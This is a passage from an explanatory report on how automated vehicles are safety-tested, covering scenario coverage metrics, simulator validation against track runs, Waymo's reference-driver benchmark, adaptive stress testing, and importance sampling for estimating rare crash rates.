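- *Coverage* is how much of the operating limits a set of scenarios addresses.

A common measure of criticality is *time to collision*, the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car travelling at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian 20 metres away has 1.8 seconds. A car travelling at 20 km/h from 10 metres away also has 1.8 seconds but needs only half the braking force to stop in time. De Gelder and colleagues conclude that no single criticality measure suits every scenario.

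One measure of complexity adds the number of actions a driver must take to the number of ways to do the task, then multiplies the sum by the number of things that need attention. A child running into an empty street can be deadly, yet it scores lower than a crowded roundabout at walking pace, which may not be very dangerous.

The meaning of a coverage percentage depends on what the tester counts. Chandra Shekar and Arab report that 1,024 simulated runs covered 100% of their parameters. They counted each parameter separately, so a value was covered if it appeared in any run. Nine runs could have achieved the same score, because the longest list has nine values and each run can use a new value from every list. The 1,024 runs could have included at most 7% of the 15,120 combinations, and half of the runs tested encounters between vehicles. Chandra Shekar and Arab also report testing 87% of the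 combinations they considered critical, which is more informative because it counts combinations.

Better methods can cover more of the parameter combinations within a scenario. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Full coverage test cases generating method for automated driving system*, report 100% coverage of a logical scenario's parameter space, compared with 84.3% for random sampling and 86.5% for combinatorial testing. But even complete coverage of a pedestrian-crossing scenario doesn't test parameters that the tester left out, or other scenarios.

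A large number of tests does not solve this problem. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of more than 32,000 simulated road tests. The programs that generated the roads came from a competition whose rules required one continuous road that never crossed itself. As a result, the collection contains no intersections or roundabouts, and generating another 32,000 roads under the same rules would not add any.

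High coverage of a list is not evidence about situations missing from it. If a tester has covered all 20 categories on a list and a colleague adds five more, coverage falls from 100% to 80%, even though the car is as safe as before. Low coverage can also mislead, because some gaps are combinations that never occur, such as rain inside a tunnel. Coverage is still useful for finding known conditions that nobody has tested.

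### Estimating what nobody has seen

Testers can get some idea of how many types of scenario their list is missing by checking how often new ones still turn up. If the last thousand miles of recordings contained 30 new types, the list is clearly incomplete. If the last million miles contained none, it is probably close to complete for those roads and conditions.

The *Good–Turing estimate* uses this idea to estimate the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type. Suppose a tester sorts *n* recorded encounters into types, and *n*₁ of the types occur exactly once. The estimate is *n*₁/*n*, which is the chance that an encounter picked at random from the data is the only one of its type.

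With 100,000 encounters and 40 types seen only once, the estimate is 0.04%, or one in 2,500. If a fleet has one encounter per mile and drives two million miles a week, it would initially meet about 800 unlisted situations a week. (These figures are invented, apart from the mileage.)

The estimate depends on how finely the tester divides situations into types. If "pedestrian crossing" is a single type, a person crawling across the road will not count as new. The estimate also assumes that future driving will resemble the recordings. It does not measure how dangerous the unseen situations are, even though one deadly type matters more than many harmless ones.

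De Gelder and colleagues describe related methods. In one, the tester counts the different sequences of manoeuvres in recorded traffic and checks whether the count levels off. Nobody knows the final total, so the tester can't express progress as a percentage. In another, the tester treats each recorded scenario as covering a small region of the possible parameter values. As recordings accumulate, these regions overlap and the total covered area grows more slowly. The tester fits a curve to this growth to estimate the largest area that could be covered, then calculates the percentage of it covered so far. However, the curve can level off even if a very rare kind of event has never appeared in the data.

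A third method measures how much uncertainty remains in the estimated frequencies of the parameter values. This can show whether more driving would improve the estimates for scenarios the tester already records, but it can't reveal a parameter that the sensors don't record.

### Choosing a small set of cases

Even a good list of scenarios is too long to reproduce on a track. Choosing only the most unusual ones would exaggerate how often the car fails, while a random selection would be almost entirely ordinary driving. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Virginia Tech for choosing a small set that balances unusual scenarios with ordinary ones.

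Feng Guo and fellow researchers used SHRP 2, a large American study of ordinary drivers that contains 33 million miles of driving. Recordings of human drivers have an advantage over data from early driverless fleets. Guo points out in Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* that companies choose safe places for their first deployments, which can bias the comparison with human drivers.

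The researchers sampled about 300,000 segments of normal driving, each 15 seconds long, and added crashes from the full study. After removing segments with missing or unsuitable data, they had 55,920 normal segments and 90 crashes. They described each with 48 measurements of the car's movement and the position and speed of the nearest vehicle. They set the number of test cases at half the square root of the total, or 118.

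The method has two steps. The first selects cases that differ from one another. It measures the similarity of two cases, *x* and *y*, as

*K*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2*σ*²)

where ‖*x* − *y*‖ is the distance between their measurements and *σ* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical cases score 1 and very different ones score close to 0. A small neural network learns which cases to favour so that the average similarity between them is low, and the program then draws 118 cases at random using those preferences. The second step gives each case a weight, chosen so that the weighted set resembles the full collection as closely as possible.

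Of the 118 cases, 77 were among the most unusual 1% of the collection, including all six of the most extreme. Unusual cases are those far from the average measurements, and they are not necessarily dangerous. Uniform random sampling matched normal driving more closely than this selection did (a discrepancy of 0.006 versus 0.020), but its cases were much more alike (an average similarity of 0.391 versus 0.067). A method that concentrated on unusual cases produced more varied ones (a similarity of 0.034) but matched normal driving much less closely (a discrepancy of 0.318).

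To score a system, the tester adds up the weights of the cases in which it crashes, divides by the weighted distance driven and corrects for the oversampling of crashes. The tester then divides the result by the human crash rate to get the *scaling risk*. A scaling risk of 2 means the system crashes twice as often per mile as human drivers.

Qian and colleagues calculated scores for hypothetical driving systems that each failed five of the 118 cases, but did not test a real system. The score was 13.9 (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 29.5) when the failures were in common situations and 0.0001 when they were in rare ones, mostly bumpy driving with few vehicles nearby. By the second score, a car that crashed in five tests would appear 10,000 times safer than human drivers, so a tester would have to report the individual failures alongside the score.

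The human drivers themselves should score 1. They scored 1.18, with an interval from 0.44 to 3.14. The interval includes the correct answer, but it is too wide to distinguish a car that is slightly safer than people from one that is twice as dangerous. A car that passed all 118 cases would score zero, and the formula for the interval doesn't work at zero because it uses the logarithm of the score.

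The selection also leaves out important dangers. The researchers excluded crashes involving only one vehicle, partly because they attribute most of them to human errors that automated systems reduce. But a driverless car can also fail without another vehicle involved, such as by driving into floodwater. None of the 48 measurements describes pedestrians, traffic lights or a school bus's stop arm, so a bus letting children off would look like any other stationary vehicle. If the recorded driver waited behind it for the full 15 seconds, the researchers would have removed the segment, because they excluded those with an average speed of 5 mph or less.

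## Running scenarios in simulation and checking the simulator

Once engineers have a list of concrete scenarios, they can run them in simulation, but they have to check the simulator as well as the car.

### One run, step by step

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps into its lane 25 metres ahead. A simulator runs this scenario in six steps:

1. *Initial state.* The simulator places the car, the pedestrian and any parked vehicles on a map and gives each a speed.
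2. *Sensor input.* It works out what the car's cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) would register from that position.
3. *Decision.* The driving software processes this input and sends steering and braking commands.
4. *Vehicle motion.* A model of the brakes, tyres and weight moves the car forward by a fraction of a second.
5. *Reaction of others.* The pedestrian and the other traffic move too, and the simulator returns to step 2.
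6. *Scoring.* When the run ends, a program checks whether the car hit anyone and how badly.

Timing matters because a car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. Waymo's simulator doesn't run in real time, so the driving software could finish all its calculations before the next sensor input arrived, which doesn't always happen in a real car. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains that the simulator corrects for this by delaying each part of the software by the 95th percentile of that part's delays on the road.

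Waymo scores collisions and serious injuries separately. A collision counts as a serious injury event if the estimated probability of serious injury is at least 5% for a crash between vehicles, 10% for an adult pedestrian or a cyclist, or 1.5% for a child pedestrian.

### Recorded traffic and traffic that reacts

A benchmark on recorded drives is *open-loop*, meaning the software's commands never move the car. In a *closed-loop simulation*, the commands move the simulated car, so if the software brakes late for a pedestrian, the car gets closer to the pedestrian and the next camera image changes.

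Even when the tested car chooses its own path, the other road users may repeat recorded movements, which is called *log replay*. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes this combination in the AlpaSim challenge, a competition for driving software.

Log replay is realistic as long as the tested car behaves much like the recorded one. If the tested car brakes earlier, the recorded car behind may drive into it, which is a false alarm. A replay can also produce a false pass. If the original driver turned left in front of a van and the van driver braked, the van in the replay brakes at that moment whatever the tested car does, so a reckless turn can look safe.

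Simulated road users that react can avoid both errors, but they may be more polite or more alert than real people. Waymo leaves some reactions out of its test. If its car swerves into the next lane to avoid a pedestrian, the test doesn't estimate the risk that a driver in that lane then hits the car, because that would require predicting what other drivers do.

A change that makes the software more cautious can still worsen its score. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, the old version of Waymo's software braked lightly and passed close by, while a new version braked earlier and harder but had more simulated collisions. Waymo judged the new behaviour more conservative and made no further changes, since it still met the pass mark. That decision may have been right, but the case shows that engineers have to look at individual runs before they rely on a change in the overall score.

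### Exact positions or simulated sensor data

A *planner-only* test skips the sensors and gives the software the exact position of everything around the car. The test is fast and shows whether the software makes good decisions with perfect information, but not whether the car would have detected a pedestrian.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared a small-scale car on an indoor track with a digital copy of both. Using its own lidar, the real car left the track or hit an obstacle in four of eight runs. The simulated car, using simulated lidar, had no failures. When given the exact positions of the obstacles, both cars completed all eight runs. The failures therefore came from perception, and the simulated lidar had too little noise to cause them.

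To get more realistic sensor data, Waymo records test drivers and mannequins acting out a scenario safely on a closed track. Engineers then change the recorded positions or speeds until the car needs an emergency manoeuvre. Waymo uses fully synthetic sensor data for scenarios that are too dangerous to act out or that need something like a tram crossing.

### Simulators that rebuild or generate scenes

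Older simulators draw a street from hand-built 3D models. Engineers can change these models easily, but the images don't look like real camera footage, and the software being tested may react to the difference. *DriveArena* (2024), which presents an early generative simulator, describes this dilemma for developers, who want scenes that are both editable and close to reality.

One solution is to rebuild real streets from recordings of a drive. A learned model renders the scene from positions where the car never was, so the driving software can steer away from the recorded path and still receive a realistic picture. AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from the chip company NVIDIA, works this way and comes with about 900 rebuilt scenes, according to NVIDIA's *What are the best tools for testing autonomous vehicle behavior*.

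A scene reconstructed from camera recordings looks worse the further the simulated car strays from the recorded route, because the original cameras didn't capture everything the car would see from its new position, such as the space behind a parked van. Waymo (2026) notes that such reconstructions break down visually when the two routes differ too much. An emergency swerve is one of the manoeuvres most likely to take the car off its recorded route.

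Waymo's alternative is its World Model, which generates the scene instead of rebuilding it. Engineers adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos, to produce lidar data as well as camera images. They can control a scene by changing the car's movements, rearranging the road and traffic, or describing what they want in words. Examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

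Waymo's fleet could hardly record many events like an elephant in the road, so simulations of them are hard to check. Without a real lidar recording, nobody can tell whether the simulated one is accurate. The Decoder points out that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with the announcement. Waymo acknowledges that quality becomes harder to keep stable as a simulation goes on, but says a more efficient version of the model can handle longer scenes.

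A simulated street can look realistic even when its physics is wrong. A written prompt can make the street look wet or snowy, but the car's stopping distance depends on the simulator's vehicle model, so engineers also have to change the tire grip in that model.

Developers can also tune their software to the simulator. *Lao Siji* chose its training method and final version using its own set of AlpaSim tests, so good scores on those tests partly result from that selection. The challenge's private leaderboard is a fairer test, but it also runs in AlpaSim, so software that exploits a fault in the simulator could still score well.

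### Waymo's reference driver

Waymo runs the same scenarios with a model of an attentive human driver to determine which collisions are avoidable. It calls the model NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Waymo (2022) describes it as an ideal that never gets distracted or tired, so no real driver performs this well all the time.

The model's reaction time comes from recordings of people who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. They reacted faster when the danger developed suddenly. The model can brake, swerve left or swerve right. The simulator runs all three and keeps the best outcome, which gives the model an advantage over a person, who has to choose one.

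For the launch of its services in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist. It sorted them into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, the software had to do at least as well as the model in every group, on both collisions and serious injuries, so good results with cars couldn't offset bad ones with pedestrians. Waymo reported that the software passed.

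The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, so the result isn't a crash rate. They also cover only dangers that someone else creates. A taxi that steers around a stopped school bus creates the danger itself, so a perfect score on this test would not have ruled that fault out. Waymo relies on hazard analysis and other simulations for such cases.

Waymo has also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of 72 fatal crashes from its service area around Chandler, Arizona, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Many involved two vehicles, so Waymo could replace each driver in turn, which gave 91 simulations. Waymo (2021) reported that its software avoided all 52 crashes in which it replaced the driver who had started the conflict. It avoided 82% of the crashes in which it replaced the responding driver, according to 9to5Google.

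The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The person who caused the crash had often broken a basic rule, such as by running a red light, and software that obeys the law will not repeat that mistake. The responding role is a harder test, and it is the one in which Waymo compared its software with the reference driver. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, give these results for 16 conflicts:

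| | Waymo's software | Reference driver |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The software also had the lower injury risk in every conflict. But the two had different outcomes in only two conflicts, where one avoided the collision and the other didn't. If they were equally good at avoiding collisions, there would still be a one-in-four chance that Waymo did better in both. Waymo was already citing the 84% figure in 2022, so the results probably describe much older software than its cars use now.

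The main objection is that Waymo's employees wrote the test, the simulator and the reference driver. They also choose the reaction time, and Kusano and colleagues explain that changing it makes the test stricter or easier. The difference between 0.75 and 1.5 seconds can decide whether a car passes, as the earlier example of a child stepping into the road showed.

Waymo based its model on human data, published the method, let the model pick the best of three manoeuvres and set a stricter reaction time for scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists. These choices make it less likely that Waymo deliberately made the model easy to beat, but they don't replace an outside check. A regulator could fix the reaction time in advance and keep some scenarios secret until the test.

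### Checking the simulator against the track

To validate a simulator, testers repeat real runs in it with the same software, starting positions and speeds. They check whether the simulated sensors register what the real ones did, whether the car follows the same path at the same times, and whether both runs get the same result, pass or fail. The last comparison matters most for a release decision. The first two help explain why results differ, and they can reveal an error that hasn't yet changed a result.

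Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a track before it opens each new driverless service. A specialist sits behind the wheel, but the car keeps driving itself even if it is about to hit something, so the targets are soft mannequins. Waymo accepts the simulator only if it produces at least as many collisions as the track and if, in most runs, the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment. A car that is further ahead has less room to stop, so both conditions favour a simulator that is too harsh over one that is too lenient.

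Comparing totals can still hide disagreement. If the simulator and the track each produce five collisions, but in different scenarios, the totals match even though ten of the simulator's 70 verdicts are wrong. The track check also leaves out high-speed crashes between vehicles, because nobody can stage them safely. Waymo depends on synthetic sensor data for these scenarios, among others, so the track check omits cases where the simulator probably most needs checking.

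### A false pass on a wet road

Return to the car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) with a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, and suppose that it is raining. The simulator shows rain in the camera images, but an engineer has left the tyres with dry-road grip. The car starts braking after half a second, when it has covered 6.9 metres. Its braking distance is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* is the deceleration. (The decelerations are illustrative.)

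| | Simulator (dry grip) | Real wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration | 7 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² |
| Distance before braking | 6.9 m | 6.9 m |
| Braking distance | 13.8 m | 21.4 m |
| Total stopping distance | 20.7 m | 28.4 m |
| Result | Stops 4.3 m short | Hits the pedestrian at about 20 km/h |

The driving software made the same decision in both cases, so reviewing its decisions would not expose the error.

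The two verdicts differ only if the pedestrian is between 20.7 and 28.4 metres away. If she is closer, the car hits her in both cases, and if she is further away, it stops in both. A tester who tries nine distances from 10 to 50 metres, five metres apart, finds agreement in eight of them. The agreement rate is 89%, even though the one disagreement, at 25 metres, is a false pass close to the car's limit. Testers should therefore choose validation runs near the point where a pass turns into a fail.

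Comparing the paths would expose this error at any distance that requires hard braking, because the simulated car slows too quickly and falls behind the real one. But testers have to run the comparison on a wet track, because a match on a dry track doesn't show that the simulator works in rain. Under draft guidance for the new UN rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, virtual tests should stay within what the tools can do.

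### How often simulation and reality agree

Lambertenghi and colleagues compared pass/fail results for two kinds of driving software, one using a camera and one using lidar. They tested both on the real small-scale car, in simulation, and in two combinations of the two. In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, the real car drives but receives simulated sensor data. In *mixed reality*, it receives real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table shows the number of failed runs.

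| | Real car | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |

Simulation gave a false alarm in the first row and false passes in the other two. No car failed under any method on an easier course, or with the lidar software in the unfamiliar room, so a tester who had run only those cases would have found that the methods agreed perfectly.

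The simulated car's movements were also wrong. Its braking distance was 12% too short and its left turns were much too tight, although its right turns were closer to reality. The researchers suspect the model was calibrated using right turns. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed the steering error but still produced wrong results because the sensor data were simulated. Mixed reality matched the number of failures in every row, which suggests that realistic sensor data mattered more here than realistic steering. The failure rates don't carry over to full-size vehicles, because the tests used a toy-sized car indoors and at most eight runs per row.

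Few researchers check every stage from sensors to safety outcomes. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* covers 235 studies, and only 61 of them measured more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle physics and safety outcomes. Fifteen studies proposed a way to narrow the gap between simulation and reality but did not substantively test whether it worked. A study that shows only that simulated images look realistic does not establish whether the car would brake for the same pedestrian in simulation and on the road.

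### Combining a few road runs with many simulated ones

Even an imperfect simulator can make road tests more informative. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rerun each road scenario in simulation and use the paired results to correct the road estimate. Suppose the car has near misses in 3.4% of its road scenarios. In simulation, the rate is 3% for those scenarios but 4% for a much larger collection, so the road sample was probably easier than usual. The method adds part of that one-point difference to the road estimate. If the pairs support adding 0.8 of it, the new estimate is 4.2%.

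The gain depends on the correlation *ρ* between the paired results. With *n* road runs and *k* extra simulated runs, the variance of the estimate falls to this fraction of its original value:

1 − *ρ*² × *k*/(*k* + *n*)

When 500 road runs are combined with 50,000 simulated ones, a correlation of 0.9 between simulated and road results makes the estimate as precise as about 2,500 road runs would. A correlation of 0.5 makes it as precise as about 660 would, and with no correlation the simulations add no precision.

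NVIDIA claims that AlpaSim reduces the variance of some road measurements by up to 83%. An 83% reduction requires a correlation of at least 0.91 under the formula. This figure is the vendor's best case, and a tester would have to measure the correlation again for other software or another city.

The method improves estimates of averages, but Luo and colleagues stress that testers have to examine rare extremes and known failures separately. Testers can't use this method or Zhao and colleagues' comparison of failure rates to check the simulator's crash predictions if no road run ends in a crash. A good correlation for near misses makes those predictions more plausible, but the car may crash for reasons that don't show up in near misses, such as failing to detect the pedestrian at all.

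## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

Even in a perfect simulator, nearly all driving would be uneventful. If a car crashes in one encounter in a million, a tester who simulates 100,000 random encounters has about a 90% chance of seeing no crash. Testers therefore use programs that guide the simulation towards dangerous situations. They want to find failures that engineers can fix. They also want to know how often failures would happen in real traffic, because the pass mark is usually a failure rate.

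A method can be good at finding failures but useless for estimating how often they occur, or the reverse. A search program that makes a car crash in 95 runs out of 100 has shown that the car can fail, but the 95% mostly reflects how aggressively the program sought crashes. Running 100 million random tests and getting 100 crashes gives a good estimate of the crash rate, but if 99 of those crashes are the same rear-end collision, engineers learn little about what else could go wrong. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) calls the search for individual failures *falsification* and treats *failure probability estimation* separately.

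### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely way in which a system can fail. Take a truck on a highway with a car about to cut in front of it. The tester first decides which disturbances the search program controls. These could be the car's movements, or errors in where the truck's sensors place the car. Each run then repeats four steps:

1. The search program picks a disturbance, such as a position error of half a metre to the left.
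2. The simulator applies the disturbance, and the driving software responds as it would to any other input.
3. The simulator moves the vehicles forward by a fraction of a second.
4. It returns the probability of that disturbance and a signal that says whether a failure has occurred.

The run ends when the truck fails or time runs out. The search program needs no access to the driving software's internals, and *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) treats the simulator as a black box too. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state of the world depends only on the current state, the action taken and chance.

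*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) describes the aim as finding the most probable run that ends in *E*, a set of states that count as failures. The tester has to define *E*, and if *E* contains only collisions, the search will never report a taxi that steers around a stopped school bus without touching anyone.

When the disturbances are independent, the probability of a run is the product of their probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the program can collect its reward one step at a time. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, use this reward:

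- Each disturbance *a* during the run earns log *p*(*a*), which is lower for less likely disturbances.
- A run that ends in a failure gets no penalty.
- A run that ends without one loses *α* + *c* × *d*, where *d* is the closest the truck came to another vehicle, and *α* and *c* are constants that the tester chooses.

The first term favours believable failures. If sensor errors follow a normal distribution, an error of *z* standard deviations lowers log *p* by *z*²/2. One error of four standard deviations lowers it by 8, while eight errors of one standard deviation lower it by 4 in total. The second pattern is therefore about 55 times as likely (*e*⁴), so if both cause a crash, the program should rank the small, persistent error above the single large one.

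The distance term lets the program learn from misses before it has found any crash. With *α* = 5,000 and *c* = 1,000, the penalty is 7,000 for a miss by two metres and 5,500 for a miss by half a metre. Without this term, all misses would carry the same penalty. The program improves by reinforcement learning, trying many disturbances and gradually favouring those that led to higher rewards.

The method has already helped to certify an aircraft safety system. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of mid-air collisions. For simulators whose internal state can't be accessed, the researchers developed a version that controls only the seeds of the random number generator. They found several categories of near-collision and reported them to the developers. A *differential* version compared ACAS X with the older system, TCAS. A car company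 could test a software update the same way, by searching for scenarios in which the new version fails and the old one doesn't.

Even a perfect search for the most likely failure wouldn't give the failure rate. The most likely path to a crash might have a probability of one in a billion. If there are also a million other paths, each with a probability of one in ten billion, their probabilities add up to one in 10,000.

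### The July 2026 study of commercial truck software

Until recently, researchers had tried these searches almost entirely on simple academic driving models. In July 2026, Warner's team, which included engineers from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, tested a commercial truck planner. Torc helped fund the work. The scenario was a highway cut-in, and the disturbance was an error in the perceived position of the nearest vehicle. The standard deviation of the error along the road grew with distance, from one metre for a vehicle alongside to two metres for one 50 metres ahead.

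The researchers compared random simulation with adaptive stress testing and *diffusion-based failure sampling*. The last method trains a diffusion model, the kind of program that generates images by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Here it generates sequences of sensor errors. The researchers run a batch of sequences, keep the 30% that brought the truck closest to another vehicle, retrain the model on those and repeat. According to *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), which introduced the method, the method's samples matched the true distribution of failures better than those of earlier methods on five test problems.

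| | Runs | Share ending in a collision | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | not applicable |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | about 3% (nine collisions) | −1,491 |

Both searches found collisions that random simulation had missed, but only the first row directly helps estimate how often the truck would crash. By the rule of three, 2,000 runs without a crash put the upper limit on the crash rate at 0.15% of such cut-ins, if the sensor errors follow the assumed distribution.

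The search settings account for much of the 94.6%. In preliminary trials that all used the same truck software, lowering the penalty *α* from 10,000 to 500 cut the share of collisions from 96% to 45%. Changing the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 cut it to 3%.

Adaptive stress testing also did worse at finding likely failures, which is its stated purpose. The gap between the two average log-probabilities corresponds to a factor of about 10⁵⁹⁹ in probability, although runs of different lengths aren't strictly comparable. The failures it found were also much alike, a problem called *mode collapse*. When Warner and colleagues grouped the error patterns, the search had often pushed the perceived position to the right for no useful purpose before pushing it left to cause the crash. The diffusion model found likelier and more varied failures, but each collision cost about 52 cents of computing,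 compared with 2 cents for adaptive stress testing.

Four of the nine collisions from the diffusion model didn't point to a mistake in the planner, because avoiding them required braking harder than 7 m/s², which the truck couldn't do. Engineers could look for a planning error in the other five.

The study covered one scenario, with small variations. When the researchers moved the cut-in five metres closer or further away, the trained search still caused a collision in all 100 runs at each distance. This suggests the weakness isn't limited to one exact position. The result doesn't show that the failures would happen on a road, and the researchers did not examine how the simulation differs from reality.

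### The mathematics of importance sampling

*Importance sampling* turns a search like this into an estimate of how often failures occur. The tester makes dangerous events more common than they are in traffic, then weights each failure to correct for the difference.

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a run *x* in ordinary traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. Let *I*(*x*) be 1 if the run ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability *μ* is the sum of *I*(*x*)*p*(*x*) over all possible runs. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves it unchanged:

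*μ* = Σ *I*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *q*(*x*)

The tester can therefore draw *n* runs from *q* and take a weighted average:

estimate = (1/*n*) × Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) × *w*(*xᵢ*), where *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

If a dangerous cut-in is 1,000 times as common in the test as in traffic, a crash that follows it counts as one thousandth of a crash. The estimate is correct on average only if the test can produce every failing run that could occur in traffic.

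If the true failure probability is one in a million and the tester wants a relative error of 10%, meaning a standard error one tenth the size of the answer, plain simulation needs about 100 million runs. The relative error is about 1/√(*nμ*), where *n* is the number of runs and *μ* is the failure probability, so a relative error of 0.1 requires *n* = 100/*μ*. *SCARCE* (2026) gives a comparable figure, about ten million runs for a probability of one in 100,000.

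Now suppose that a sampler makes failures occur in 10% of runs and that every failure has a weight of 0.00001. The average is still right, because 0.1 × 0.00001 is one in a million. The relative error is now

√(0.9/(0.1 × *n*)) = 3/√*n*

This reaches 10% after 900 runs, about 90 of which end in a failure, and reduces the tester's work by a factor of more than 100,000.

Testers cannot set such equal weights exactly, because the common weight is the failure probability divided by the share of failing runs, and the failure probability is what they are trying to estimate. In practice, samplers rely on a guess about where the failures are.

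### Unequal weights and missing failures

Suppose the one-in-a-million total consists of two kinds of crash that are equally common in traffic. In one, a car cuts in, and in the other, a driver runs a red light. Crashes still occur in about 10% of the test runs, but the sampler may produce the two kinds in very different proportions:

| How often the sampler produces red-light crashes | Weight of each red-light crash | Runs needed for 10% relative error |
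|---|---|---|
| 5% of runs, the same as cut-in crashes | 0.00001 | 900 |
| 1 run in 100,000 | 0.05 | about 2.5 million |
| Never | none | no number is enough |

The middle row is the most misleading. A tester who stops after 900 runs has a 99% chance of seeing no red-light crash. In that case, the estimate will be about one in two million, half the true rate, even though the calculated error will still be about 10%. If one red-light crash occurs, its large weight raises the estimate to about 56 times the true rate.

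In the last row, more runs only make the tester more confident in the wrong answer. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies rare outputs of language models, calls the general problem *under-coverage*. Under-coverage can produce extreme weights or a collapsed estimate even when the sampler has made failures more frequent.

Search methods can also sample failures unevenly in driving simulations. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared a diffusion model with the cross-entropy method, an older technique that repeatedly adjusts a simple distribution towards the failures it has found. In one scenario, the older method produced too few failures from two regions and too many from a third that was rare. The diffusion model had a failure rate of up to 21.34%, but the older method had the higher rate in that scenario, so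 a tester who ranked them by failure rate would have chosen the more distorted sample.

Drawing a fixed share of runs from ordinary traffic offers some protection. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this so that the test can eventually reach every failure. With a share of 10%, no run's weight in the estimate can exceed 10, and the estimate no longer has a permanent bias.

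"Eventually" can be a very long time, though. If red-light crashes appeared only in the ordinary share, the tester in the example would need about 500 million runs, five times as many as in plain simulation. Yang and colleagues therefore also update their prediction of where the system will fail as results come in. Updating should help once the test has produced a few failures of a new kind, but not with kinds that haven't appeared.

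### Adversarial traffic

Each vehicle on a busy street makes a new choice several times a second. If a sampler altered the choices of eight vehicles ten times a second for a minute, each run's weight would be a product of 4,800 ratios, and the weights would vary enormously. The *naturalistic and adversarial driving environment* avoids this by leaving nearly all the traffic unaltered.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) starts with a traffic model built from recorded driving. Every tenth of a second, each simulated driver chooses one of 31 levels of braking or acceleration or a lane change to either side, for a total of 33 possible actions. The model gives the probability of each action in the current situation.

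The program then looks for the vehicle most likely to cause a crash with the tested car. For each action a vehicle could take, it multiplies the probability that a driver would take it by the estimated probability that a crash would follow. It adds these products to get the vehicle's *criticality*. If every vehicle's criticality is zero, traffic continues naturally. Otherwise, the program makes the dangerous action of the vehicle with the highest criticality more likely and leaves the other vehicles' behavior unchanged.

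Suppose a driver would naturally cut in once in 10,000 such moments and the program raises this to one in ten. If the driver cuts in, the run's weight is multiplied by 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. If not, it is multiplied by 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11, because the test has made ordinary behaviour slightly too rare. The weight of a whole run is the product of these ratios, most of which are exactly 1.

A neural network learns how strongly to raise the probability at each critical moment. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in a related task of producing crashes, because almost every moment it learned from was harmless. *Dense reinforcement learning* removes the harmless moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together. In the crash task, this removed 80.5% of complete runs and 99.3% of time steps, and the network then learned to cause crashes.

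For estimation, the reward has to discourage crashes that have large weights rather than simply encourage crashes. The researchers also tried having the network gather its training data with its own latest strategy. The share of runs that crashed rose sharply during training, but the finished sampler underestimated the crash rate. They fixed this by gathering all the data with one unchanging strategy.

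In the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. The crash rate was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per run in natural traffic and 3.21 × 10⁻³ in the adversarial traffic, about 20,000 times higher. The weighted estimate agreed with the natural rate. Plain simulation needed 190 million runs to get a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%, while the new method needed an average of 91,000.

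Crashes became 20,000 times as common, but the test became only about 2,100 times shorter. With equal weights, about 9,300 runs would have been enough, so the unequal weights made the test about ten times longer. The improvement was still large, and the comparison with 234 million natural runs is unusually strong evidence that the method worked in that simulator.

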